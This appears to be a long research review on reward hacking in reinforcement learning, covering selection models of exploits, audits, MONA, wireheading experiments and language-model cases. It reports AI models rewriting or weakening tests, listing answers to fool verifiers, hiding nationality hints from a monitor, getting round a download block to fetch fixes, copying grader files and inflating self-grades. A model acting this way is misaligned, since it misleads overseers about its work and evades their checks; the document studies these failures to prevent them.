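A model can produce more correct responses even as the hacked share of its accepted responses grows. If the acceptance rate p rises from 50 to 90 percent while the hacked share q rises from 10 to 30 percent, correct responses increase from 45 to 63 percent of all responses. Correctness falls only when p·(dq/dt) exceeds (1 − q)·(dp/dt), that is, when the shift towards hacks removes more correct responses than the rise in acceptance adds.

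Moya and colleagues tested the equation on contextual bandits, simple tasks in which a policy sees a prompt and gives one response. Each of the eight prompts had 16 correct, 16 hacked and 16 rejected responses, and the policy had four parameters that all the responses shared. The researchers could set the leakage at the start of training by altering the features of the rejected responses. Acceptance began at two-thirds and the hacked share at 30 percent.

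| Initial leakage | Hacked share needed for growth at the start | Correctness as acceptance rose |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | None | Rose briefly, then fell |
| −1 | 25% | Rose, then fell |
| −3 | 75% | Rose throughout |

With an initial leakage of −1, correctness improved throughout when the hacked share started at 10 percent and declined throughout when it started at 50 percent. A small neural network that learned its own features showed the same pattern. The threshold of one-half is therefore a special case, and with positive leakage even a very rare hack gains on correct responses.

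### The language-model run

Moya and colleagues then trained Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits from a table. A correct answer had twelve digits, but the verifier checked only the last two. Every prompt included a hint that had the right last pair but was wrong before it, so a model could pass by copying the hint. They first taught the model by example to give correct answers, copied hints and answers the verifier would reject, then ran 20 rounds of GRPO with a total of 320 responses.

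Acceptance on test prompts rose from 69.5 to 99.4 percent, while correctness fell from 30.5 to 2.2 percent. The hacked share of accepted responses rose from 56 to 98 percent. All five runs changed in the same directions. If the ratio of hacked to correct responses had stayed fixed, as in the replicator equation, correctness would have risen to about 44 percent, so modelling training as selection in a population greatly overestimated correctness here.

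The researchers taught the model this exploit, so the experiment does not show how a model finds one. It also does not show a rare exploit spreading, because the hacked share was above half from the start. In a second set of runs, the share started at 61 percent and reached 99.5 percent.

The tie in reward may also hold only between correct and hacked responses, not between the strategies that produce them. The rejected examples were correct answers with the last digit changed, so an answer that began correctly might still fail at the end, while a copied hint passed. Before GRPO, about half of the responses that were not hacks were correct. If the failures mostly resembled the rejected examples, working out the answer earned about 0.5 on average and copying the hint earned 1. Many real tasks are likely to have a similar gap. If honest attempts pass 30 percent of the time and an exploit always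 passes, the exploit has an average advantage of 0.7, and premise 3 applies in its original form.

### Why the training record cannot reveal hacks

Reward rises whether a model is learning the task or learning to fool the verifier. Moya and colleagues proved that the two cases can't be told apart from the rest of the training record either, even if it includes every prompt, response, reward, probability and gradient.

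Two hypothetical worlds have the same model, verifier and random numbers, but every accepted response is correct in one and some are hacks in the other. The verifier gives the same rewards in both, so the updates, later responses and records are also the same. An alarm based only on the record must therefore go off equally often in both worlds, which makes its detection rate equal to its false-alarm rate.

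Knowing that some hacks exist doesn't help. Suppose there are two worlds, and the correct responses in each are the hacks in the other. Any rule for judging a particular accepted response will be wrong at least half the time in one of the worlds, and any update that makes hacks rarer in one makes correct responses rarer in the other. The common practice of penalising a model for moving away from its original policy doesn't help either, because the penalty limits how far the model moves but not in which direction.

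The proof assumes that the verifier is the only source of information about which responses are correct. Someone who knows the digit table can recognise a wrong answer by reading it. Hacks are therefore detectable in principle, but only with knowledge from outside the verifier.

An *audit* checks an accepted response against the real task to determine whether it is a hack. Moya and colleagues used audits to estimate the direction of parameter change that would make hacks more likely, and subtracted that direction from each update. They first removed any part of it that, when subtracted, would have slowed the rise in acceptance.

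When the researchers audited every accepted response, the language model reached 97.2 percent correctness instead of 2.2 percent. When they audited a quarter of them, it reached 95.2 percent, with an average of 72 audits per run instead of 293. A simpler correction, without the step that protects acceptance, ended slightly higher, at 98.4 percent with full auditing and 96.1 percent with a quarter. But it was slower. After five rounds of full auditing, it had reached 66 percent correctness, compared with 85 percent for the correction that included the step. The information from the audits seems to have mattered more than how the researchers used it.

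In terms of premise 4, the audits selected more strongly against the exploit. They didn't have to be numerous, but they did have to be accurate. These audits were always right, and any accepted response could be audited. An exploit that also fooled the auditors would escape correction.

### Where the comparison with a population fails

Reinforcement learning trains a single network, so the nearest thing to a population is the range of responses that network might give. Barzdukas and colleagues made this range easy to see by training Gemma 3 1B on two characters' answers to multiple-choice questions, each labelled A or B. Alice answered A questions correctly and refused B questions, and Bob did the reverse. The model then answered as each character about half the time.

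After reinforcement learning on A questions alone, the model answered as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 percent on A questions and fell from 40 percent to zero on B questions, although the questions differed only in their label. Training had selected Alice, along with her refusals, from a mixture of two policies. Barzdukas and colleagues made the mixture deliberately and don't expect natural failures to look much like it, but it does show that a single network can behave like a population.

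The experiment also illustrates the effect of shared parameters. In the replicator equation, whether a type gains or loses share depends on its own score and the population average. In a network, an update based on one response can change the probability of responses that were not sampled. The model lost its ability to answer B questions even though reinforcement learning included none. Leakage is another example, since rejected responses can affect the balance between correct and hacked ones.

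Unlike mutations, which are random, updates are also directed. A gradient specifies how to alter each parameter to make a successful response more likely, so training can reinforce a success far more efficiently than evolution can. But updates don't take later steps into account, so training may still miss a much better response if every small step towards it scores badly, just as walking was harder than falling for Sims's creatures to evolve.

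Finally, no response goes completely extinct, because a softmax gives every response some probability. With a reward gap of 0.2, honest work still has a probability of about 0.025 percent under a policy gradient after 10,000 of the time units used in the first table. Under the replicator equation, its share would be negligible. In practice, a response that is rare enough never appears in a sample, so training can't strengthen it directly. But a change to the shared parameters may make it common again, whether it is honest work or an exploit the designers thought they had removed.

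### Whether to talk about reward as selection

People who describe reinforcement learning as selection often do so to avoid describing a model as wanting its reward. Sam Ringer makes the case clearly in *Models Don't "Get Reward"* (2022), arguing that the reward only determines how the update changes the model's parameters. The model therefore never receives anything like the biscuit in the common comparison with dog training, in which a dog likes biscuits and learns to sit in order to get more. A closer comparison would be to ask 100 dogs to sit, breed from those that do and kill the rest.

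Ringer applies this to CoinRun, a video game in which researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin to the left, the agent still went right. This is much less surprising if training is selection than if the agent wanted the coin, because going to the coin and going right had always earned the same reward. The two rules were tied, like the correct and hacked responses, so the outcome depended on where training started and how the network was built.

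Describing reinforcement learning as selection is useful because it shows that an exploit can last without a motive, but the description can mislead in other ways. A dog breeder doesn't need to know anything about dogs' brains. Reinforcement learning is in this respect more like studying a single dog's brain and operating on it, because the gradient depends on exactly how the network produced its behaviour.

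Reward is also sometimes visible to the model. One reader of the essay pointed out that designers can give a model its reward as an input, though common methods don't. Some methods also train an estimator of future reward, which sometimes shares parameters with the policy.

Ringer goes too far in treating it as obvious that a model will learn a goal other than getting more reward. A policy that predicted what the scoring function favours and acted on that prediction would score well, so an update would strengthen it. Ringer's revised account of deception includes a similar case, in which a model pursues an internal goal closely correlated with reward. Whether training would reach such a policy is a separate question from whether the policy would score well, and describing training as selection makes the two easy to confuse.

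### Evolution strategies for language models

If premise 5 is right, replacing the gradient with a method closer to evolution should not get rid of exploits. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) appear to have found otherwise in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*. They trained language models of up to eight billion parameters with *evolution strategies*, and list a weaker tendency to reward hack among the method's advantages.

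In each round, the method makes a set of copies of the model, 30 in the experiments, and adds random noise to all the parameters of each copy. It scores the copies and averages the noise patterns, giving positive weight to those that scored above the mean and negative weight to those below. It then moves the original model's parameters slightly in the resulting direction. On Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target, the method raised the accuracy of a Qwen model with three billion parameters from 10 percent to 60.5 percent, compared with 32.5 percent for the best of the reinforcement learning methods.

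Evolution strategies vary copies of a model at random, as evolution does, but no copy survives to the next round. Instead, a single model is updated each round, and when the random changes are small, its average update follows the gradient of the score. Evolution strategies are therefore a kind of gradient ascent that estimates the gradient by trial and error, and they are closer to reinforcement learning than their name suggests.

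Qiu and colleagues report that when they trained models to give concise answers, the models trained with reinforcement learning tended to exploit the reward unless a penalty was added, while those trained with evolution strategies behaved reasonably without one. They suggest that this is because evolution strategies raise the average score of many slightly different models, which is harder to do with an exploit than raising the score of one model.

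That explanation works for fragile exploits, which a little noise would break, but not for robust ones. For example, if a reward favours short answers, nearly every copy that gives an empty answer will score well.

The way the copies choose their responses may matter more. Qiu and colleagues had each copy always choose its most probable next word, so that any difference in score came from the noise in the parameters. A response with a probability of 0.001 would then appear only if the noise made each of its words the most probable choice. GRPO samples responses at random, so it would produce the same one about once in 1,000 attempts. Evolution strategies may therefore find fewer of these improbable exploits without being any less likely to reinforce the ones they find.

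Evolution strategies do not keep a model close to where it started either. According to *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026), models trained this way drift several orders of magnitude further than models trained with GRPO, and they get worse at tasks they could do before. In that comparison, GRPO included a penalty for drifting, which may account for part of the difference. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) turned the penalty off to compare the two methods more cleanly.

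The evidence for less reward hacking thus comes from one type of task, and the proposed mechanism applies to only some exploits. A better test would start both methods from a model that already exploits a flawed verifier some of the time, as Moya and colleagues did with GRPO, and measure how quickly the share of exploits grows under each method.

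## How a learner finds an exploit, by chance or by planning

Training can strengthen an exploit only after the learner has tried it. Premise 2, that variation reaches exploits without foresight, held for many evolved programs. But some exploits are much harder to find by chance than an empty list. In reinforcement learning, the difficulty depends mainly on how many steps an exploit takes before it earns any reward.

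Suppose an exploit needs n particular actions in a row, the learner picks each of them with probability p, and only the last one earns a reward. One attempt then succeeds with probability p^n, and the first success takes 1/p^n attempts on average. With ten actions at p = 0.1, the probability of success is one in ten billion.

| Steps needed | Average attempts until the first success | Chance of any success in a million attempts |
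|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Practically 100% |
| 3 | 1,000 | Practically 100% |
| 5 | 100,000 | 99.995% |
| 6 | 1 million | 63% |
| 7 | 10 million | 10% |
| 10 | 10 billion | 0.01% |

A run of a million attempts would almost certainly find the five-step exploit and almost certainly miss the ten-step one. Even a run a thousand times longer would have only about a 10 percent chance of finding the ten-step exploit.

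Theorists call a task of this kind a combination lock. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) describes a learner that starts by valuing every action at zero. Its estimates all stay at zero until it happens to sample the entire rewarded sequence, so it learns no more from getting nine of ten steps right than from getting none right. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) notes that adding occasional random actions works tolerably well in one-step problems but can fail disastrously in a combination lock. Real tasks can have the same structure. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) compares a chain of this sort to Montezuma's Revenge, a video game known for how rarely an untrained player scores.

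This arithmetic helps explain why people long associated elaborate tampering with intelligence. According to *AIXIjs* (2017), a "sufficiently intelligent" learner will take control of its own reward signal. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) suggests that wireheading securely could require control over all existing infrastructure, which nobody would expect random actions to achieve. It also describes how a planner might begin. A planner that suspects its reward is just whatever number someone types at a certain keyboard can gain by testing that idea.

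Wireheading can also be simple. In the demonstration that accompanies *AIXIjs*, the agent moves around a grid and can set its reward to about 10^16 by stepping on a particular tile, which even an agent with no intelligence could do by chance.

### How training can shorten the search

The calculation assumes that p stays fixed and that nothing before the last step earns a reward. If every step of the ten-step exploit earned a reward, the learner could learn the steps one at a time. Each step would take about ten attempts to find, so the learner would find the whole sequence in about 100 attempts, plus the repetition needed to make each step reliable.

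*Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022) illustrates this with a maze whose goal is 13 moves away. If only the goal earns a reward, the number of attempts needed to find it grows exponentially with the distance. A trail of small rewards makes the goal easy to find. But if the trail leads to the wrong corner, the learner gets stuck there and would need exponentially many more attempts to find the goal. The targets in CoastRunners formed a trail of this kind.

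Training for the intended goal can also bring a learner closer to an exploit. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, added faults to three simulated robots. One of them, a two-legged runner, got a bonus from a faulty sensor whenever the front of its body was low and it was moving fast. Random movements were unlikely to trigger the fault, yet an ordinary learner learned to exploit it. The robot's normal reward was for running, and learning to run fast probably helped because speed was one of the two conditions for the bonus.

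A learner with no foresight may therefore find a long exploit if each stage is rewarded, because the number of steps matters less than the longest stretch without a reward.

### A one-step exploit that training failed to outgrow

Learners find one-step exploits almost at once. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, studied how further training affects these exploits. The agents had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a small grid within 640 steps. Besides a reward for reaching the goal, each agent had three artificial needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need grew over time, and the matching event relieved it.

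D is the sum of the squares of the three needs. At each step, the agent gained extra reward equal to any fall in D, or lost reward equal to any rise. Over an episode, these rewards add up to D's starting value minus its final value, because the intermediate values cancel. The needs started at 0.5 each, so D started at 0.75, and an agent could never earn more than that from its needs. Some researchers have proposed bounded rewards like this one as a safer target for training, since they leave little to gain from extreme behaviour.

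Metoyer then let the agents wirehead by making one of their seven actions reset all three needs to zero without penalty. Agents with this action learned the task in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second task, with a key and a locked corridor, agents learned in 0 of 20 runs with the action and 20 of 20 without it.

The trained agents ignored the task, although they could have earned more reward by doing it too. An agent that never reached the goal could get at most 0.75, and the trained agents got about 0.7. On each of 200 layouts that Metoyer checked, an agent could have earned at least 1.46 by using the reset once or twice and also reaching the goal. According to Premise 3, selection favours the higher score, but here the lower-scoring behaviour lasted through two million steps of training.

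The agents had hardly learned to do anything, including tamper. Their actions stayed close to random, and in the settings where needs grew slowly they used the reset less often than chance. An agent that acts at random presses the reset about 91 times in a full episode, which is probably enough to keep its needs low throughout. Metoyer suggests that such an agent already collects nearly all of the 0.75 on offer, and that the frequent small rewards for relief then drown out the rare reward for reaching the goal. This explanation is untested, but it fits the results. Of the 80 agents, 79 reached the goal by chance at least once, typically after about 27,000 steps, but training didn't strengthen the behaviour enough for most of them to keep it. Of the 77 that reached the goal and still failed to learn the task, only 7 had partly learned it before losing it again.

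A small charge for each use of the reset changed this:

| Cost per reset | Runs that learned the task |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 |
| 1 | 20 of 20 |

Metoyer had predicted, before running the experiment, that a cost of 0.1 would not be enough.

Some agents without a reset found a slower exploit, repeatedly dropping the key and picking it up again. None did this when needs grew slowly, but 18 of 20 did when each need grew by a thirtieth per step. The habit relieved one need while the other two rose almost to their maximum, so it lost reward overall. Starting agents near the goal early in training did not reduce the habit, which appeared in 10 of 20 agents, compared with 9 of 20 otherwise. This result did not support Metoyer's expectation that the agents had settled into the habit before they ever found the goal.

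The experiments cover two small tasks and one training method, with few changes to its settings. Metoyer didn't vary the bonus that this method gives for acting randomly, which could matter a lot because the failed agents were nearly random. Still, the results show that an exploit can last without being the best available strategy if it is easy to learn and training is poor at learning anything else.

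### Sharp changes as learners become more capable

Some exploits appear only in more capable learners. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) made an early systematic study of this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine flawed rewards for an Atari game and for simulations of road traffic, epidemic policy and blood glucose control, then trained policies of different sizes on each reward. With five of the rewards, larger networks did worse on the intended goal, and with four of those five the drop was sudden.

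In one of the traffic simulations, the policy controlled cars joining a highway. The intended goal was a short average commute, but the reward was average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slightly slowed the cars already on the highway. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. The cars on the highway greatly outnumbered those on the ramp, so average speed rose, but the average commute became much longer because some cars never arrived.

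The training methods that Pan and colleagues used adjust a policy from the rewards of actions it has tried, without simulating the consequences of new ones, so this need not be the point at which a learner becomes able to plan. A larger network can represent a wider range of behaviour, so training can produce more kinds of policy. The experiments don't show whether larger networks tried the exploit sooner or only learned it better after trying it.

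Greater capability didn't always make things worse. In the Atari game, agents were rewarded for keeping a plane alive while shooting as little as possible, and the intended goal was a high game score. Larger networks generally flew better and scored more. But some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game continued, which earned them the survival reward without flying.

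The sudden drops mean that developers can miss an exploit if they test only small models. A designer who had seen only the smaller networks merge without blocking the ramp would have had little reason to expect the larger ones to block it. Checking that the reward usually agrees with the goal would not have helped much either, because the two were positively correlated in most of the cases.

### Cutting the link between the steps of an exploit

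In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tried to stop a learner from acquiring multi-step exploits, even ones that nobody can recognise. They define these as exploits that need at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. For example, a program might first weaken a test and later pass it with bad code. Weakening the test earns nothing by itself, so training can reinforce that step only by giving it credit for the later reward.

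Ordinary reinforcement learning does exactly that. In a situation s, it favours the action a with the highest value of

r(s, a) + expected later reward,

where r(s, a) is the immediate reward. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, instead favours the action with the highest value of

r(s, a) + A(s, a).

Here A(s, a) is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be, made without seeing what follows. The foresight now comes from the overseer, and an action that prepares an exploit gains nothing unless the overseer approves of it.

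In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model graded whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem well. Ordinary training taught the model to write easy tests. When asked for a function that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then wrote a function that returned its input unchanged. Under MONA, the model earned less measured reward but did better on a separate set of good tests. The two methods used the same grades, and the model tried the exploit under both.

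Another experiment used a grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent was supposed to push one box into the hole, and a camera would then detect it and end the episode. The agent could score twice by first blocking the camera with a box, then pushing both boxes into the hole. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the original data that agents exploited the camera in 91.5 percent of episodes after ordinary training and in none after MONA.

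Farquhar and colleagues also applied MONA to an agent that already exploited the camera every time, and the agent unlearned the exploit. Since this agent had already found the exploit, MONA must have worked by changing what training strengthened, rather than simply by keeping the agent away from exploits.

In the third environment, the exploit developed gradually. A language model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then decided on each loan from its own summary. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the right decision perfectly, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70 percent of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to hint at nationality through tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. At first, an untrained copy of the model could read the hints almost as well as the trained model,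 but the trained model later became better at it. The model need not have planned these secret messages, because even crude hints earned reward from the start and training could refine them.

MONA has several costs and gaps:

- It also blocks good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that it could have learned the famous move 37 that the program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol, which looked like a mistake to experts.
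- It doesn't stop one-step exploits. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer.
- It fails if approval depends on results. When the overseer in the loan task approved summaries according to the decisions that another model made from them, the hints about nationality came back.
- An agent can still start a long exploit by accident, if the opening move happens to look good for other reasons.

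Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they prefer monitoring behaviour and correcting the reward. Approval is also hard to automate. Heath replaced the ideal overseer in the camera task with a simple trained one and saw no exploits in the best run, but the agent behaved as intended only 11.9 percent of the time, compared with 99.9 percent under ideal approval. Most of Heath's training runs lasted between 768 and 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original. An agent that can barely push a box can't exploit the camera either, so the absence of exploits is little evidence about whether trained overseers are safe.

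### What a planner can find, and what it can refuse

A planner can find an exploit in its model of the world instead of finding it by chance. Suppose again that a lock has ten steps, with ten possible actions at each step, and that a wrong action ends the attempt. A planner with an accurate model can work backwards, finding which of the ten final actions earns the reward, then which of the ten actions before it leads there, and so on. This takes about 100 calculations, compared with ten billion attempts by chance, and the planner can then perform the exploit on its first attempt.

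How far ahead a planner looks also limits which exploits it can find. In some of the camera experiments, Farquhar and colleagues gave the agent a complete model of the grid and varied the number of steps over which it added up rewards. An agent that considered only one step never blocked the camera, while agents with longer horizons did so more often. When blocking the camera took two or three boxes instead of one, the exploit first appeared at longer horizons.

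Foresight can also keep an agent away from an exploit. Many people avoid trying cocaine because they expect it to be rewarding and to change what they want. A reinforcement learner that explored everything would try the drug many times and become addicted. A learner that could predict this, and already cared about something else, would have a reason to refuse the first dose. It might never wirehead, because it had deliberately left that part of the world unexplored.

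The argument assumes that the agent values something other than reward before it meets the drug, understands how experience will change it, and controls what it tries. The argument also works best if reward and the agent's aim diverge only in a few recognisable situations. If human raters decide the reward, an agent may be able to do slightly better on almost every task by working out what they will like. The agent then has no single temptation to avoid, and training can gradually push it towards reward-seeking.

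The best way for an agent to protect its aims also depends on the training method. If each experience strengthens whatever produced it, avoiding the drug makes sense. If training instead keeps or discards whole policies by their total score, as evolution does, the agent might do better to collect the reward, since a policy that scores well survives along with its aims. An agent that protects its aims may still be unsafe, because it might fix them in place before they are what its designers wanted.

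A related idea is to have an agent judge possible futures by its present values. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) examines Bill Hibbard's argument that such an agent would not wirehead if its values concerned the state of the world instead of the reward signal. A false signal would leave the world unchanged, so the agent would gain nothing by it. The paper shows that the agent might still wirehead, because some sets of values favour self-deception directly.

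Opryshko and colleagues implemented the idea as Modification-Considering Value Learning. When an experience brings an unexpected reward, the system trains two copies of the learner for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without it. It then scores both copies using the learner's current estimates of reward. If the copy trained with the experience scores lower, the system discards the experience.

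In their simplest example, an agent learns to move a box upwards. It then meets a faulty cell that gives five points each time, but repeatedly collecting them moves the box down. The copy that trains on this experience heads for the faulty cell. The current estimates still favour moving the box up, so this copy scores lower and the system rejects the experience. When collecting the five points doesn't interfere with moving the box, the system accepts them.

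Across four grid tasks and three simulated robots, the method did about as well as a learner trained on the true reward, while ordinary learners exploited faults in the reward. Looking ahead was essential, and a version that only compared the learner before and after a single update did not reliably prevent exploits, because the learner's estimates already favoured the new behaviour by the time it appeared.

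The comparison with refusing a drug is imperfect, since this learner has already taken the action and just does not learn from it. The designers also built the forecast into the training process, so the learner did not have to come up with it. Training the robots took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long with this method. The method also needs some initial experience free of exploits, and did no better than an ordinary learner without it. Opryshko and colleagues point out that it would not stop the CoastRunners boat. Once the learner's estimates include points for targets, circling in the lagoon looks like an improvement.

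### Why language models are a different case

Before reinforcement learning begins, a language model has already trained on text about programming, testing and cheating, so its first attempts are not random. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act. Suppose the earlier training and the reasoning together raise the probability of each correct step in the ten-step exploit from 0.1 to 0.5. The whole sequence then succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts instead of once in ten billion. At 0.9 per step, it succeeds about 35 percent of the time.

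Prior habits can also keep a learner from trying some behaviours. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues once accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that mentioning nationality increased the model's reward. The model still hinted at nationality instead of stating it. They think its tendency before training not to mention nationality affected what it tried. A learner that started from random text would not have had this tendency, but it would have been very unlikely to write a loan summary at all.

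A model may repeat a trick it has read about without predicting the result, which takes knowledge but not planning. It may also plan an exploit by inspecting a test, working out what the test fails to check, and writing code accordingly. Wang and colleagues describe agents built on language models that game their evaluators over several steps and may hide their intentions in long chains of reasoning. Random variation would be unlikely to produce such behaviour unless the earlier steps were also rewarded.

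The reinforcement learning update can strengthen such an exploit without foresight, so language models can still provide evidence about premise 3, but they are much weaker evidence for premise 2. Learners that start with no knowledge of the task provide better evidence for premise 2, and they have mostly found exploits that take few steps or give reward along the way.

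## Growth of exploits when language models are trained against automatic checks

Premise 3 implies that an exploit that receives more reward than honest work will become more common during training. Researchers can't distinguish an exploit from a correct answer by the reward alone, so to test this on a language model they need a separate evaluation of each answer that isn't used in training. Several recent experiments include such an evaluation.

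### Listing the answers instead of finding the rule

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave models puzzles that describe some trains and their cars and label each train eastbound or westbound. The model is supposed to find a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". A weak verifier checks only that the answer gives the right label to every train in the puzzle, so a model can also pass by listing the eastbound trains by name. A stricter verifier renames all the trains and cars before it applies the answer. A real rule still works, but a list fails because it refers to trains that no longer exist.

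Helff and colleagues trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B, an open model, for about 500 steps each, one with rewards from the weak verifier and the other with rewards from the strict one. They scored both copies with both verifiers. In the run with the weak verifier, the two scores rose together until about step 250. After that, the weak verifier's score kept rising while the strict one's levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. In the run with the strict verifier, the two scores stayed together throughout.

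Since the runs differed only in the verifier, this is good evidence that the weak check caused the exploit to grow. The late, sharp start also fits a policy gradient, under which a rare exploit grows too slowly to notice for a long time. But the scores don't show whether the model was already listing trains occasionally before step 250 or first tried it around then. With one run per verifier, the timing could also be partly luck.

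*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) made a similar comparison in mathematics. At each checkpoint, GPT-4o regraded the model's answers to 1,000 training questions. The reward drifted away from GPT-4o's grades when the verifier was a language model fine-tuned for verification, but not when it was a set of fixed rules or a small language model without that fine-tuning.

### Exploits learned from a few bad examples

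An exploit can also enter a model before reinforcement learning begins. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) used a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model gets one file with the puzzle and another with the test, and it can edit both. It can pass by solving the puzzle, by changing the target to a number it can reach, or by rewriting the test so that everything passes. The researchers checked each answer against the original puzzle, but they rewarded the model mainly for passing the test and slightly for correct formatting.

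Eight models were first trained by reinforcement learning alone. Only two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to exploit the test. The other six got better at the puzzle, so an obvious loophole in the reward was not always enough to produce an exploit.

Next, the researchers fine-tuned models on about 15,600 worked examples from OpenAI's o4-mini before the reinforcement learning. They had kept every example that passed the test, which is common practice. But o4-mini had sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a solution, so about 1.2 percent of the examples (fewer than 200) were exploits. The fine-tuned models still hardly ever cheated at the start of reinforcement learning, but several learned the exploit within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B ended up using it in over 96 percent of their answers.

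The bad examples caused the exploit, at least in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When Khalifa and colleagues removed them and repeated the same training, the exploit rate stayed near zero for the whole run, and the model solved about 78 percent of the puzzles. They also varied the share of bad examples, using sets of 2,000 examples of which 5, 10 or 20 percent were exploits. In all three of the small models they tested, the exploit appeared latest with the 5 percent set. In Llama-3.2-3B, the exploit rate reached about 80 percent with every set. In Qwen2.5-3B, it levelled off at about 19 percent with the 5 percent set and at roughly half with the other two.

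The delay is expected under selection, because an exploit that starts rarer takes longer to spread. The levelling off is harder to explain, since an exploit with a fixed advantage should keep spreading until it takes over. The advantage may have shrunk. An attempt that rewrites the test always passes, so it does better than honest work only as long as honest attempts sometimes fail, and this advantage becomes small once the model is good at the puzzle.

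The examples may also have determined which exploit spread. After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct nearly always cheated by rewriting the test, as o4-mini had sometimes done. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, always changed the target instead.

How readily a model picks up exploits also depends on the environment. In the number puzzle, Qwen3-4B used the exploit in fewer than 20 percent of its answers, even after fine-tuning on the bad examples. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) reports that the same model reached 79 percent in a different coding environment when the researchers did nothing to prevent exploits.

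### Models that grade themselves

The models that Africa and Ting trained needed no bad examples to learn their exploit, because it took a single step. Their reward was the grade they gave themselves, so they only had to give themselves top marks.

For comparison, Africa and Ting trained other models with the same prompts but left their grades out of the reward, so any difference between the two groups comes from including them.

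They also proved that the exploit is the best strategy when the grade is the reward. If honest grading earns at most r < 1 and the top grade always earns 1, the top grade earns at least 1 − r more every time. On news summaries, where accuracy was about 0.20 even when an outside measure set the reward, honest grading would have earned about 0.8 less than the top grade. The difference is small on tasks the model does well.

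Since a grade can't be higher than 1, a model can't overrate itself by more than its average error. For example, Mistral-7B got 75 percent of its arithmetic right while grading itself, so it could overrate itself by at most 0.25. This limit may be part of the reason why grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 on summaries but only 0.20 when the task was to judge whether a film review was positive. Slight inflation on an easy task is therefore weak evidence of honesty. Africa and Ting explain the difference by arguing that a model's expected reward from honest work is lower when the task is ambiguous, which makes the certain reward from a high grade more attractive.

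Separating the grade from the reward removed grade inflation on arithmetic and film reviews, but not on summaries. The grade no longer affected the reward, so selection favoured neither high nor accurate grades. But each update changed the probability of the answer and the grade together, so a high grade became more likely whenever it happened to accompany a good summary. Africa and Ting warn that separation may not be enough for a model that understands its situation, since it could inflate its grades to influence other outcomes, such as whether developers deploy it.

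### Exploits in developers' own training runs

The Qwen team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes exploits that appeared while the team trained a commercial-scale model with 80 billion parameters. The model had to fix real bugs in software hosted on GitHub. People had already fixed these bugs, so the answers existed online and sometimes in the code's later history. The team removed that history and the links to the online copies before training.

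This worked until the later stages of reinforcement learning, when the model began to reconnect the code to GitHub or to download the fixed version with other commands. The team couldn't cut off the internet, because the model needed it for legitimate work such as installing software, so they blocked any command that contained both a link to a code repository and a word associated with downloading, and told the model why. They then compared training with and without the block. With it, performance on a standard test still improved and the model learned to work for longer, going from about 50 turns per task to 130. After reading transcripts, the team concluded that the block had effectively eliminated the exploits.

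The report attributes the new exploits to the model's growing ability. If so, training both made the model better at finding ways around the restrictions and rewarded the ways that worked. The published curves show scores, not the number of exploits, so they can't be used to separate the two effects.

Adams, Patankar and Martin, in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, describe a similar surprise at the AI company Poolside. Over one weekend, a model in training jumped by 20 percent on a coding benchmark to about 64 percent, which would have put it first on the public leaderboard. The evaluation team was suspicious because the model had not improved similarly on other benchmarks. It turned out that the model could still read the later history of the code.

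### Whether reinforcement learning is the cause

These runs show exploits growing during reinforcement learning, but not whether reinforcement learning makes models more inclined to exploit in general. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* looked for this tendency by giving 13 finished models realistic multi-step tasks, such as searching logs or speeding up a program, and recording any shortcuts they took. One task, searching a 50-megabyte log for certain entries, takes about eight commands. OpenAI's o3 instead found a file left over from the grading system and copied the answers from it in two commands.

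Rates of exploitation ranged from zero to 13.9 percent. The most informative comparison is between two DeepSeek models that share the same design and initial training. DeepSeek-V3 then learned mainly from worked examples and showed exploitation in 0.6 percent of cases. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from the initial training to reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9 percent. The difference was similar in all four families of tasks. The two models completed similar shares of the tasks, 78 and 81 percent, so a difference in ability is unlikely to explain it.

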